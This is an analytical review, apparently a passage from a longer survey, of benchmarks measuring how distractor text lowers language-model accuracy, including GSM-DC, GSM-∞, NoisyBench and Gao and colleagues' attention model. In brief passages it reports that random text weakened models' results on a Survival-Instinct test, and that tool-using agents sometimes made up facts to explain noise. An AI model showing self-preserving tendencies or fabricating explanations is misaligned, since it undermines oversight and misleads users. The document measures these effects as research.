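*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests the objection most directly, in a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, never released the NoOp problems, so the rerun used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses, of which GPT-5.5 approved only 117 as truly irrelevant. The approved clauses included a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a problem where the customer wanted fewer. GPT-5.5 rejected a clause in which three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers.

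With all the clauses included, scores fell about as much as in 2024. With only the 117 approved clauses, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of these drops was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that many NoOp-style clauses are ambiguous, and that the tested models can ignore a clause that clearly doesn't apply. It is weaker evidence that ambiguity caused the whole effect. A language model did the filtering, so it may have removed clauses that mislead language models along with those that are really ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses, but the two models agreed only modestly, with one keeping 12% and the other 36%. The drops were close to zero with either selection, but neither selection includes the original problems.

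### Building the problem as a graph

The dispute arose because whether a NoOp clause is irrelevant depends on how people read it. Generating the problem from a diagram of its calculations avoids this, because the diagram determines which sentences are irrelevant. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with the GSM-DC benchmark in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*

Each problem begins as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means the second quantity depends on the first. The program picks a quantity to ask about and lists the quantities needed to find it, placing each after those it depends on. This list is the solution path, and its length is the number of reasoning steps.

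The program then adds distractor nodes. Arrows may run from the solution path to a distractor, but never from a distractor to the path. A distractor can therefore use quantities from the solution without affecting the answer. Finally, the program uses templates to turn the graph into sentences and shuffles the distractor sentences among the others.

One of the examples asks how many meat markets Arts Campus has. In simplified wording, it runs:

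| Sentence | Role |
|---|---|
| Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets. | step 1 |
| Engineering Campus has 4 T&T supermarkets. | distractor |
| Science Park has one more Zion market than Arts Campus has T&T supermarkets. | step 2 |
| The seafood supermarkets on Arts Campus equal its T&T supermarkets, its meat markets and Science Park's Zion markets combined. | distractor |
| Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as Science Park has Zion markets. | step 3 |

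The solution goes from 3 to 4 to 16. GSM-DC keeps numbers small by using only the remainder after division by 5, so the recorded answer is 1. The sentence about seafood supermarkets mentions both Arts Campus and its meat markets, so a keyword matcher would rank it as highly as the sentence that gives the answer. But the number of seafood supermarkets depends on the number of meat markets, so the sentence isn't needed to find the answer.

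Yang and colleagues gave each solution three scores, all of them pass or fail:

- Answer accuracy requires the correct final answer.
- Path accuracy requires every necessary dependency and no unnecessary quantities, whatever the arithmetic.
- Step accuracy also requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities that the solution has already defined.

A model that calculates the number of seafood supermarkets but still answers "1" passes the first test and fails the other two. Step accuracy can therefore fall because of an unnecessary step that doesn't change the answer. It also measures only the steps that a model writes down, which may not be how the model reached its answer.

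### How errors grow with noise and depth

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with 2 to 5 steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. Accuracy fell as the number of distractors increased. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy dropped from 43% with 1 distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. Answer accuracy also declined but stayed relatively high, so the models gave wrong answers less often than their step accuracy suggests.

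Distractors did more damage to longer solutions. Yang and colleagues describe the growth in errors with a power law:

error rate ∝ m^δ

Here m is the number of distractors, and a larger δ means errors grow faster. For Grok-3-Beta, the estimated δ is about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones.

The second estimate doesn't fit the scores above. Grok-3-Beta's error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.42, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.13. A δ of 0.49 would multiply the errors by 3.8 and push the error rate past 100%. The scores clearly show that accuracy fell, but the power law isn't a safe way to predict by how much.

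Fifteen distractors make a problem much longer than one does, so some of the loss may come from length alone, as in the padding experiments by Du and colleagues. Depth and noise also aren't fully independent. GSM-DC limits the graph's total size, so a longer solution leaves less room for distractors.

### Training with distractors

A model might do badly on these problems because it has seen few like them. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on 30,000 generated problems with up to 15 steps. They trained separate versions on clean problems and on problems with different levels of noise, then measured step accuracy on problems with up to 15 steps and on ones with 16 to 22.

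| Training problems | With distractors, up to 15 steps | With distractors, 16–22 steps | Clean, up to 15 steps | Clean, 16–22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 35.9% | 13.2% | 82.0% | 17.1% |
| Few distractors | 64.8% | 6.9% | 67.3% | 7.1% |
| Moderate number | 65.8% | 7.2% | 69.4% | 10.0% |
| Many distractors | 78.0% | 18.6% | 82.3% | 19.9% |
| Mixture of levels | 73.2% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 15.6% |

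Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on noisy problems of familiar length and did not lower accuracy on clean ones. Training with few or a moderate number also improved accuracy on noisy problems of familiar length but lowered the other three scores, so the effects of distractors did not simply grow with their number.

Distractors also seem to have disrupted the arithmetic. On noisy problems with up to 15 steps, the version trained on clean problems followed the right path 41.3% of the time but got every step right only 35.9% of the time. For a version trained with distractors, the two figures were 74.7% and 73.2%.

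The gains hardly carried over to longer problems. Even the best version fell from 78.0% to 18.6% on noisy problems beyond the trained length, and it did almost as badly on clean ones. It had learned to ignore distractors in this kind of text, but not a procedure that works at any length. Jia and Liang's retrained system had a similar limit, as it failed when the distractors appeared in a different place.

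Yang and colleagues improved results on longer problems by having the model propose several next steps and a second model score them. This raised the accuracy of the version trained on many distractors from 18.6% to 24.2%.

### Noise that a search system cannot remove

Distractors are a weak test if a simple program can delete them. *GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether retrieval-augmented generation could do this. On a task from RULER, an earlier benchmark for long texts, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% when it read all 8,192 tokens. With two retrieval systems that passed it at most 2,048 tokens, it still scored 82.4% and 98.4%, so most of the noise was easy to filter out.

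GSM-∞, like GSM-DC, generates arithmetic problems from graphs in which arrows run from the solution to the distractors but never back. Zhou and colleagues found that the distractors didn't confuse the retrieval systems when linked to one another, but did when most were linked directly to quantities in the solution, because each distractor sentence then mentions something the problem needs. They call this second arrangement a "spider topology", with the real problem as the body and the distractors as legs.

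One experiment compared three kinds of noise in texts of about 8,000 tokens: generic statements such as "The sky is blue", commentary written by GPT-4o, and the spider distractors. With the first two, a retrieval system did better than Llama 3.1 70B reading the whole text. With the spider distractors, the retrieval system could not separate the noise from the problem, and Llama did far better. A retrieval system can therefore serve as a baseline, like the word-overlap ranker.

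GSM-∞ scores a model by adding up its percentage accuracy at each number of operations until accuracy drops below 5%. Perfect accuracy at one additional operation count adds 100 points.

| Model | No noise | 8K tokens | 16K tokens | 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,606 | 935 | 477 | 314 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,842 | 1,182 | 896 | 813 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2,187 | 927 | 682 | 564 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,542 | 479 | 395 | 356 |

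DeepSeek-V3 was the best of these four models without noise and the worst at 32,000 tokens, so doing well on clean problems doesn't guarantee resistance to noise. As in GSM-DC, adding noise also makes the text longer, so the table can't show how much of the drop in performance comes from length.

More operations also lowered scores on problems without noise. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short problems, then dropped steeply and levelled off near zero. An S-shaped curve fitted this pattern closely for models of very different ability. The models differed mainly in the number of operations at which accuracy dropped.

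### Four steps among 128 distractors

A purely logical task avoids the errors that arithmetic adds. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested 16 open models on chains of rules such as "If X0 then X1" and "If X1 then X2", with random made-up names in place of X0, X1 and X2. Given that the first item is true, the model has to classify the last as true, false or indeterminate.

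In the distractor test, the chain always has four steps, and the number of irrelevant rules doubles at each level, from 1 to 128. Each model answered 20 problems per level. For most models, testing stopped once accuracy dropped below 95%.

Most models stayed accurate with up to 32 distractors, although Llama 3.1 8B fell to 90% with 32. With 128, Gemma-4-E2B, Phi-4-mini and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 80%, while Qwen3.5-9B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 3 27B still scored 100%. The 14B version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped the most, scoring 65% with 64 distractors, and wasn't tested with 128. That score is 13 correct answers out of 20, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. One of its seven errors was a response without a readable answer.

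A separate test lengthened the chain to as many as 128 steps, with no distractors. Two of the 16 models fell below 95%, compared with seven in the distractor test. At 128 steps, the 14B DeepSeek-R1 scored 85% and the 8B version scored 70%. The prompts in the two tests are about the same length (128 rules in one and 132 in the other), so length alone is unlikely to explain why distractors caused more failures. One remaining difference is that distractors separate the rules of the chain, so the next rule the model needs is often further away.

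Long chains hurt performance much more in GSM-∞ than in the logic test, but the steps in GSM-∞ are harder. An arithmetic step may combine several quantities, and an early mistake affects later steps. In the logic test, each step only requires finding the rule that begins with the current name.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the correct answer in both tests was always "True". A program that always prints "True" would score 100% on both tests and 0% on a third, where one premise contradicts the chain and the expected answer is "Indeterminate". Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 3 27B nearly matched this pattern, scoring 100% on the first two tests and 0.3% and 0%, respectively, on the third. They may still have applied the rules, since the prompt never told them to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. But their scores don't show whether they inferred the answers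 or just tended to answer "True". Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the test needs a balance of true and false answers.

The distractors were also easy to discard, because they shared no names with the chain and a program could eliminate them by following matching names. Drops in accuracy are more informative here than perfect scores, because the accuracy of a model that always output "True" would never have dropped.

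### From generated text to natural text

Generated problems are good for showing that distractors lower performance, and by how much. In the GSM-DC training experiment, the noisy test problems had the same solution paths as the clean ones, so the added sentences must have caused the drop from 82.0% to 35.9% for the model trained on clean problems, whether through their content or the extra length. Few tests with natural documents allow such a clear comparison, because documents differ in many ways at once.

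Controlled generation can produce odd text. In one GSM-IC problem, Jessica is 24 and her friend Claire is 18. The added sentence says that 20 years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica, which would make him 14 when Claire was born. In GSM-DC, which uses modular arithmetic, a campus with four times four meat markets has one. Scores on these problems may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model reads ordinary prose, since odd sentences could lower them and familiarity with the templates could raise them.

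Natural text also rarely makes clear which details are relevant. In GSM-DC, a sentence matters only if an arrow in the problem's graph leads from it towards the answer. In a real request, a remark about small kiwis might be irrelevant or might be the main point, and the reader has to judge which. Because the graph fixes what is relevant, GSM-DC doesn't test this judgement, and a high score is little evidence of how well a model would make it.

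In *GSM-Noise*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered school arithmetic problems to resemble messy input from real users. The noise could lower the scores of open models such as Llama and Qwen, while closed models handled it better. Having a model tidy up the problem before solving it raised scores by 2 to 12% with prompting alone, and by 3 to 25% after reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good results. *GSM-Noise* is limited to arithmetic problems with a single right answer, but Lee and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks by adding distractors to established benchmarks.

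## Distractors added to established benchmarks

NoisyBench, from *Lost in the Noise* by Lee and colleagues, is a collection of eleven altered benchmarks. Its questions range from competition mathematics to customer service, so it can test whether noise harms performance on many kinds of tasks.

### How NoisyBench works

Three of the eleven benchmarks ask questions about retrieved documents, three test reasoning, three test alignment (here, whether a model avoids social bias and other unwanted behaviour), and two test an agent that uses tools. Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four conditions:

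- no distractor
- random documents, with 100 unrelated documents per question
- random chat history, with 20 unrelated conversations between people and chatbots
- a hard distractor made for that task

The distractors come before the question. When Lee and colleagues put the random chats after the question instead, models tended to answer the last message in the chats, and scores fell sharply.

The three retrieval benchmarks come with their own hard distractors. For the other eight, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a long document for each question. It was instructed to write text that "makes the problem harder without changing the correct answer", for example by echoing the question's details, common mistakes or reasoning that nearly works. A language model then checked that each distractor left the question unchanged and didn't contain or imply the answer. This filter removed 2.7% of the data.

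That is a very low rejection rate. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, GPT-5.5 rejected 88% of the clauses that Claude had written to be irrelevant. The rates needn't match, because a separate document is easier to keep irrelevant than a clause inside a problem. But the instructions for the NoisyBench filter also fit the task poorly. They describe the distractor as an "incorrect option" that should be factually false and of the same type as the right answer, such as a date if the answer is a date. Those criteria would suit the wrong choices in a multiple-choice test, but with long documents the filter could accept text that asserts something untrue. Some of the hard distractors may therefore really be false documents.

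### Results by task

The table shows the scores of two of the seven models with no distractor and with hard distractors.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini-2.5-Pro, clean | Gemini-2.5-Pro, hard | DeepSeek-R1, clean | DeepSeek-R1, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA | Answering from search results | 65.6 | 64.0 | 60.4 | 41.4 |
| MultihopRAG | Combining several documents | 84.0 | 33.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |
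| MuSiQue | Linking several facts | 87.3 | 37.4 | 80.0 | 67.2 |
| BBEH-Mini | Difficult logic problems | 70.2 | 35.2 | 55.3 | 39.6 |
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 83.2 | 76.0 | 41.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 84.4 | 69.8 | 81.6 | 76.3 |
| Self-Awareness | Potentially harmful behaviour | 97.9 | 92.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Survival-Instinct | Potentially harmful behaviour | 84.4 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
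| BBQ | Social bias | 94.0 | 60.5 | 93.0 | 33.7 |
| TauBench Retail | Serving a shop's customers with tools | 74.8 | 25.2 | 63.9 | 26.3 |
| TauBench Airline | Serving an airline's customers with tools | 52.0 | 44.0 | 53.5 | 38.7 |

Distractors hurt the two models most on different benchmarks. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 51 points on MultihopRAG and under 5 on AIME25, while DeepSeek-R1 lost about 7 on MultihopRAG and about 35 on AIME25. A single score for resistance to distractors would hide this difference.

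The MultihopRAG result should be read with some caution, because Qwen3-30B has two very different scores. With hard distractors, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b scored 63.3 and 72.4, and the other five models scored between 26 and 33, with Qwen3-30B at 28.0. But in a later experiment, Lee and colleagues list a score of 61.0 for Qwen3-30B on the same benchmark, also with hard distractors and before any extra training. They may have used a different version of the model. If not, some detail of the set-up can change a model's score by 33 points, and Gemini's 51-point drop may not be entirely due to poor reading.

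The losses on TauBench Retail are more consistent. All seven models lost more than half their score with hard distractors, and unrelated chats alone cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 74.8 to 40.0. The scoring may explain part of these losses. Lee and colleagues used pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which magnifies small losses when k is more than 1. With four independent attempts, a model that succeeds on 93% of attempts would score 75%, and one that succeeds on 71% would score 25%.

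For most of the other benchmarks, the paper reports using pass@k, with eight attempts where the original benchmark didn't set a number. But the scores look more like averages over single attempts. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so eight independent random guesses would include a correct answer 90% of the time, yet DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the seven models, scored 30.0 without distractors. If the scores are averages, this model was already close to the 25% chance level, and its drop to 27.4 with hard distractors means little.

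The averages also hide how differently random and hard distractors affect bias. Lee and colleagues argue that even random text can make a model misaligned, citing drops on BBQ from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1. However, their results list both lower scores under hard distractors. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with random chats, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.0 and 85.0. BBQ questions have three options, so DeepSeek-R1's 33.7 is about what guessing would score. The model may have stopped using the question properly rather than become more prejudiced.

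Better evidence for their argument comes from Survival-Instinct, where random chats lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7 and random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 84.7 to 49.5. DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 100 with random documents. In a separate test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, random documents raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's refusal rate from 38% to 49% without making it more likely to refuse harmless questions. Random text can therefore make a model's behavior on safety tests better or worse.

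### Where the 80% figure comes from

The largest drop in *Lost in the Noise*, 80%, was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Lee and colleagues' abstract reports a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models, as does the version listed for the ICLR 2026 conference. The introduction names Gemini-2.5-Pro as one of these models, but its average fell by 38.3%.

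It is also a fall in a harmonic mean, which for eleven scores is

harmonic mean = 11 ÷ (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₁)

A score near zero has a very large reciprocal, which can outweigh those of all the other scores. With hard distractors, the small model scored 0.8 on TauBench Retail, one of eleven benchmarks, and the reciprocal of that score makes up 72% of the sum in the formula. Even without distractors, the model scored just 10.2 on Retail.

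The table below compares the published harmonic means with ordinary arithmetic means calculated from the same scores.

| Model | Harmonic mean, clean → hard | Fall | Arithmetic mean, clean → hard | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 → 50.2 | 30% | 75.4 → 59.8 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 → 47.6 | 34% | 75.8 → 57.1 | 25% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 → 45.6 | 35% | 73.3 → 54.2 | 26% |
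| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 → 48.0 | 38% | 80.2 → 57.0 | 29% |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 → 35.0 | 40% | 63.5 → 40.5 | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 → 32.7 | 44% | 62.7 → 40.3 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 → 6.3 | 81% | 48.5 → 26.8 | 45% |

The headline figure falls to 45% with the arithmetic mean. With the harmonic mean, it is 51% if TauBench Retail is left out. The choice of mean matters even more for random documents, where the small model's fall is 64% by the harmonic mean and 25% by the arithmetic mean.

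A loss of a fifth to nearly a half is still large. The models also rank in almost the same order by either measure, which supports Lee and colleagues' finding that the best model on clean input isn't always the one that loses least. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the highest clean average and lost a larger share of it than three weaker models.

Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally resisted distractors better, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did about equally well.

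### Other possible causes of the drops

Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote many of the distractors and was also one of the models tested. Its distractors might mislead it less than they mislead other models, or they might affect some of the other models more than others. Its small loss on AIME25 is weak evidence of such a bias. It lost 4.5 points while four of the other models lost between 11 and 35, but gpt-oss-120b lost only 3.0 and Gemini-2.5-Flash 3.3. The distractors in the retrieval benchmarks came with those benchmarks, so Gemini-2.5-Pro's authorship can't explain its largest losses there.

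Length is harder to rule out. On every benchmark but AIME25, most distractors added more than 12,000 tokens to the clean input. Chroma, a company that makes search databases, tested 18 models in *Context Rot* and found that scores varied with input length even on simple tasks. Du and colleagues had found the same with blank padding. Some of the gap between the clean and noisy conditions must therefore come from length. The AIME25 results also aren't strictly comparable with the rest, because their distractors were much shorter.

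Lee and colleagues did control for length in one experiment. They mixed random documents, random chats and hard distractors, shortening each kind to keep the total length the same. The mixture of all three lowered scores more than any one kind did alone, so the content of the distractors mattered too. They also sorted question-distractor pairs by similarity in meaning, and accuracy fell as similarity rose. Because hard distractors are meant to resemble the question, this second result can't fully separate the effect of similarity from the effects of other differences between hard and random distractors.

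NoisyBench's main results use one noise level for each kind of distractor, so they can't show how performance declines as noise increases. Gao and colleagues found that this decline is far from linear.

Lee and colleagues also gave the models tools such as a search program and a calculator. The tools raised scores on clean input, but the models did worse with them than without them in all three noisy conditions. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model with tools tends to rely on whatever text it receives, and that an early mistake then affects later steps.

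*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) runs a similar test on tool-using agents by adding noise. In most of its scenarios, models that reason at length before acting were less robust than models that don't. Their written reasoning often failed to filter out the noise, and they sometimes made up facts to explain it. Lee and colleagues likewise found that longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy when hard distractors were present.

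### Attempts to fix the problem

If models fail because nobody has told them to expect distractors, better instructions should help. If they fail because they can't pick out the relevant text, training them to do so should help more. Lee and colleagues tried several methods on three of the open models:

- Prompting: instructions designed to help the model search a large body of text and reason over it.
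- Fine-tuning: further training in which the model learned to imitate examples that gave both the answer and the reference text supporting it.
- Answer reward: reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers.
- Source reward: the same training with an additional reward for identifying the helpful text. Lee and colleagues call this Rationale-Aware Reward, or RARE.

For the source reward, the model copies or paraphrases the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning. A second model compares that part with the correct reference and decides whether to give the reward. The training questions come with different combinations of distractors and hints. Hints are background texts that help with the question but don't contain the answer.

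The table gives the arithmetic mean over the eleven benchmarks with hard distractors, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 26.8 | 50.3 |
| Prompting | 35.5 | 33.2 | 50.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 25.2 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Answer reward | 40.8 | 39.7 | 50.8 |
| Answer and source rewards | 42.9 | 42.4 | 52.7 |

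Prompting barely changed the two Qwen models' performance, and fine-tuning made both much worse. Lee and colleagues think that fine-tuning made the models lose some of their earlier abilities. They also tested three methods that repeatedly rewrite the prompt or keep notes for the model. These helped little, partly because the methods rely on language models to tidy the text, and distractors mislead those models too.

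The combined rewards did best for all three models, but most of the improvement in the two smaller models came from the answer reward. Adding the source reward gained only another 2 to 3 points. The published percentages make the gains look larger, again because of the harmonic mean. For the Llama model, the combined rewards raised the average from 6.3 to 25.6, a gain of 306%. Lee and colleagues also list an incorrect average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents after training with both rewards. The eleven scores in that row have a harmonic mean of about 45.

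The success of the source reward suggests that many errors happen when a model chooses which text to rely on. During training, the share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell while the number of right answers rose. A model that couldn't do the task would gain little from a reward for finding the right passage. Lee and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each word, as Qwen3-4B solved simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant additions. The model gave far more attention to the distractor's words when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits the same explanation, though a model may also attend to a distractor because it is already confused.

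On all three retrieval benchmarks with hard distractors, the Llama model did slightly worse with rewards for both the answer and finding the right source than with the answer reward alone. For example, it scored 45.0 instead of 47.0 on MultihopRAG and 30.3 instead of 34.3 on MuSiQue. This is unexpected, because a reward for finding the right source should help most when the task is to answer from documents. Training with both rewards also raised scores on clean input, so the models may have become better readers in general. The fine-tuned models had also learned from examples that cited the right reference, so practice at citing sources isn't enough by itself.

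### The strongest models of 2026

All seven models tested on NoisyBench date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models do much better on a related test, MRCR. As LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes it, the model reads a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and has to retrieve one particular response. In the eight-needle version, a model might have to reproduce the third of eight poems about the same animal, with the other seven acting as hard distractors. A model that found all eight and picked one at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

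In March 2026, even the best models often failed at this in very long texts. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at one million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts of between 512,000 and one million tokens. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, show how quickly this changed:

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
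|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

The software developer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI may have solved one of the lasting problems with long texts. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 is close behind in the shorter range, scoring 98.5% on AnotherWrapper's leaderboard *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)*. OpenAI's comparison has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini.

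So neither a very long text nor seven near-copies of the right item hurts GPT-6 Astra's performance much. But MRCR is easier than NoisyBench in one respect, because the request states exactly which item to find. The model has to keep count of similar items, but it doesn't have to judge whether a document is relevant or combine facts from several documents.

A test called GraphWalks comes closer to that. The model reads a long list of links between points and answers questions about the network they form. According to Agentpedia, a website that summarised Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos 5 had an F1 score of 97.5 at one million tokens when it had to find the points that link directly to a given one. When it had to follow links outwards over several steps, its score was 79.4, down from 91.1 with 256,000 tokens.

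Irrelevant rules still caused some loss of accuracy on short logic problems in mid-2026. In *QMFOL* (2026), a program generated 576 problems and added up to 20 distractor rules to each. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4 lost some accuracy, but less than most other models. The distractors also turned some wrong answers into right ones, so the net change in accuracy understates how many answers they affected.

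The drops in long-text retrieval have therefore nearly disappeared in the best model, but smaller drops remained in multi-step tasks, at least in models from mid-2026. Every model tested in NoisyBench lost more than half its score on TauBench Retail, which involves customer-service work. MRCR and GraphWalks don't include such work, so progress on them can't show whether that weakness persists.

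## Whether more noise means more difficulty

When a test has easy, medium and hard versions, each with more distractors than the last, the questions rarely get harder at every step and by about the same amount. In long texts, a fairly small share of hard distractors can cause most of the drop in accuracy, and adding many more may change little.

### The first drop of ink

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao and colleagues kept the length of the text fixed and varied the share of hard distractors from 0 to 100%. Each text contained the gold passage and enough distractors of 100 to 150 tokens each to fill the remaining space, all in random order. The distractors that weren't hard were repeated filler in one series and random Wikipedia passages in the other.

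The questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, where most questions are about a single fact, and from HotpotQA. The researchers tested four models on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 200 questions for each setting. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. The researchers checked 400 of its grades by hand and found 17 correct answers that it had marked wrong.

The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with filler as the weaker distractor.

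| Share of hard distractors | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 68.0 | 91.5 |
| 1% | 85.5 | 69.0 | 88.0 |
| 3% | 78.0 | 51.5 | 83.0 |
| 10% | 72.5 | 45.5 | 84.5 |
| 20% | 70.5 | 34.0 | 81.5 |
| 40% | 66.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 |
| 100% | 62.0 | 32.5 | 77.5 |

Suppose a tester labels noise levels of 0%, 40% and 100% as easy, medium and hard. Llama-3.1-8B would score 87.0, 66.0 and 62.0, a drop of 21 points from easy to medium but only 4 from medium to hard. With 200 questions, each score could be off by up to about 7 points, so the second drop might be due to chance. With levels of 0%, 3%, 20% and 100%, this model's score would fall by 7.5 to 9 points at each step.

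Those levels wouldn't suit every model. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 77.5 when all the distractors were hard, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B scored when 3% were. A tester who wants difficulty to rise in even steps has to try several levels on the models being tested.

To measure how much of the damage comes early, Gao and colleagues defined a drop ratio:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) ÷ (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

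If accuracy fell in a straight line, the first tenth of the range would account for 0.1 of the total loss in accuracy. Gao and colleagues report 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B on the questions in the table, but its scores give 22.5 ÷ 35.5, or 0.63. The 0.58 matches Llama-3.1-8B instead. Both models had more than half of their total loss in the first tenth of the range.

These are the ratios for all four models at 128,000 tokens, calculated from the published scores with filler:

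| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

All sixteen ratios are above 0.1, though the largest model's decline on PopQA is much closer to a straight line than the others. The ratio is unreliable when the total loss is small. For example, on HotpotQA with random passages in place of filler, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.0, 43.5 and 48.0 at the three levels, which gives a meaningless ratio of 5.5.

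### Why the curve is steepest at the start

Gao and colleagues explain the curve by how a model divides its attention. The model gives every token a score, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total, so the attention weights always add up to 1. A distractor can therefore gain attention only if other text loses it.

Suppose that every token in the gold passage has the score z. Tokens in hard distractors score lower by a margin Δh, and tokens in the weaker distractors by a larger margin Δe. The gold passage has G tokens and the distractors have T, of which a share p are in hard distractors. Before the division, the contributions are:

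- gold passage: G × e^z
- hard distractors: p × T × e^(z − Δh)
- weaker distractors: (1 − p) × T × e^(z − Δe)

The question and instructions also contribute something. Dividing every contribution by that of the gold passage gives

attention on the gold passage = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

where a = (T/G) × e^(−Δe), b = (T/G) × e^(−Δh), and c stands for the question and instructions. Gao and colleagues leave out G, which amounts to treating the gold passage as a single token, but the curve still falls and flattens in the same way.

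Hard distractors have the smaller margin, so b is larger than a and the denominator grows linearly with p. The slope of the curve is −(b − a) ÷ denominator², so the curve is steepest at p = 0, where the denominator is smallest. Adding 1 to a denominator of 1 halves the attention on the gold passage, while adding 1 to a denominator of 30 lowers it by only about 3%.

For example, suppose a context contains the gold passage, one hard distractor and 99 easy ones, each counted as one token. The gold passage scores 9, the hard distractor 8 and each easy one 1. Each passage contributes the exponential of its score, which is about 8,103, 2,981 and 2.7 respectively, so the hard distractor outweighs all 99 easy ones together.

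| Hard distractors out of 100 | Calculation | Attention on the gold passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,103 ÷ (8,103 + 272) | 0.97 |
| 1 | 8,103 ÷ (8,103 + 2,981 + 269) | 0.71 |
| 10 | 8,103 ÷ (8,103 + 29,810 + 245) | 0.21 |
| 50 | 8,103 ÷ (8,103 + 149,048 + 136) | 0.05 |
| 100 | 8,103 ÷ (8,103 + 298,096) | 0.03 |

To see whether real models have such margins, Gao and colleagues examined attention heads, the small units in a model that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. They selected the heads that attend most to the gold passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, hard distractors scored about 2 to 3 below the gold passage and filler about 7 to 10 below. The average gap between hard distractors and filler was 5.83, so one token of a hard distractor received as much attention as about 340 tokens of filler. At that rate, hard distractors that make up 10% of the distracting text account for 97% of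 the attention it receives.

These measurements support the assumption behind the formula, but the formula predicts attention rather than accuracy. If the margins are 2.5 and 8.3 and the gold passage makes up a thousandth of the text, the predicted attention on that passage is 0.80 with no hard distractors, 0.11 with 10% and 0.01 with 100%. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 62% of questions correctly at 100%. The model combines many heads over many layers, and it may know some answers from training.

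The formula also treats all hard distractors as equally strong and keeps the margins constant. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between hard distractors and filler shrank from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90% were. This makes the later part of the curve even flatter than the formula predicts. The formula leaves out where the gold passage is and whether the model has to combine it with another passage.

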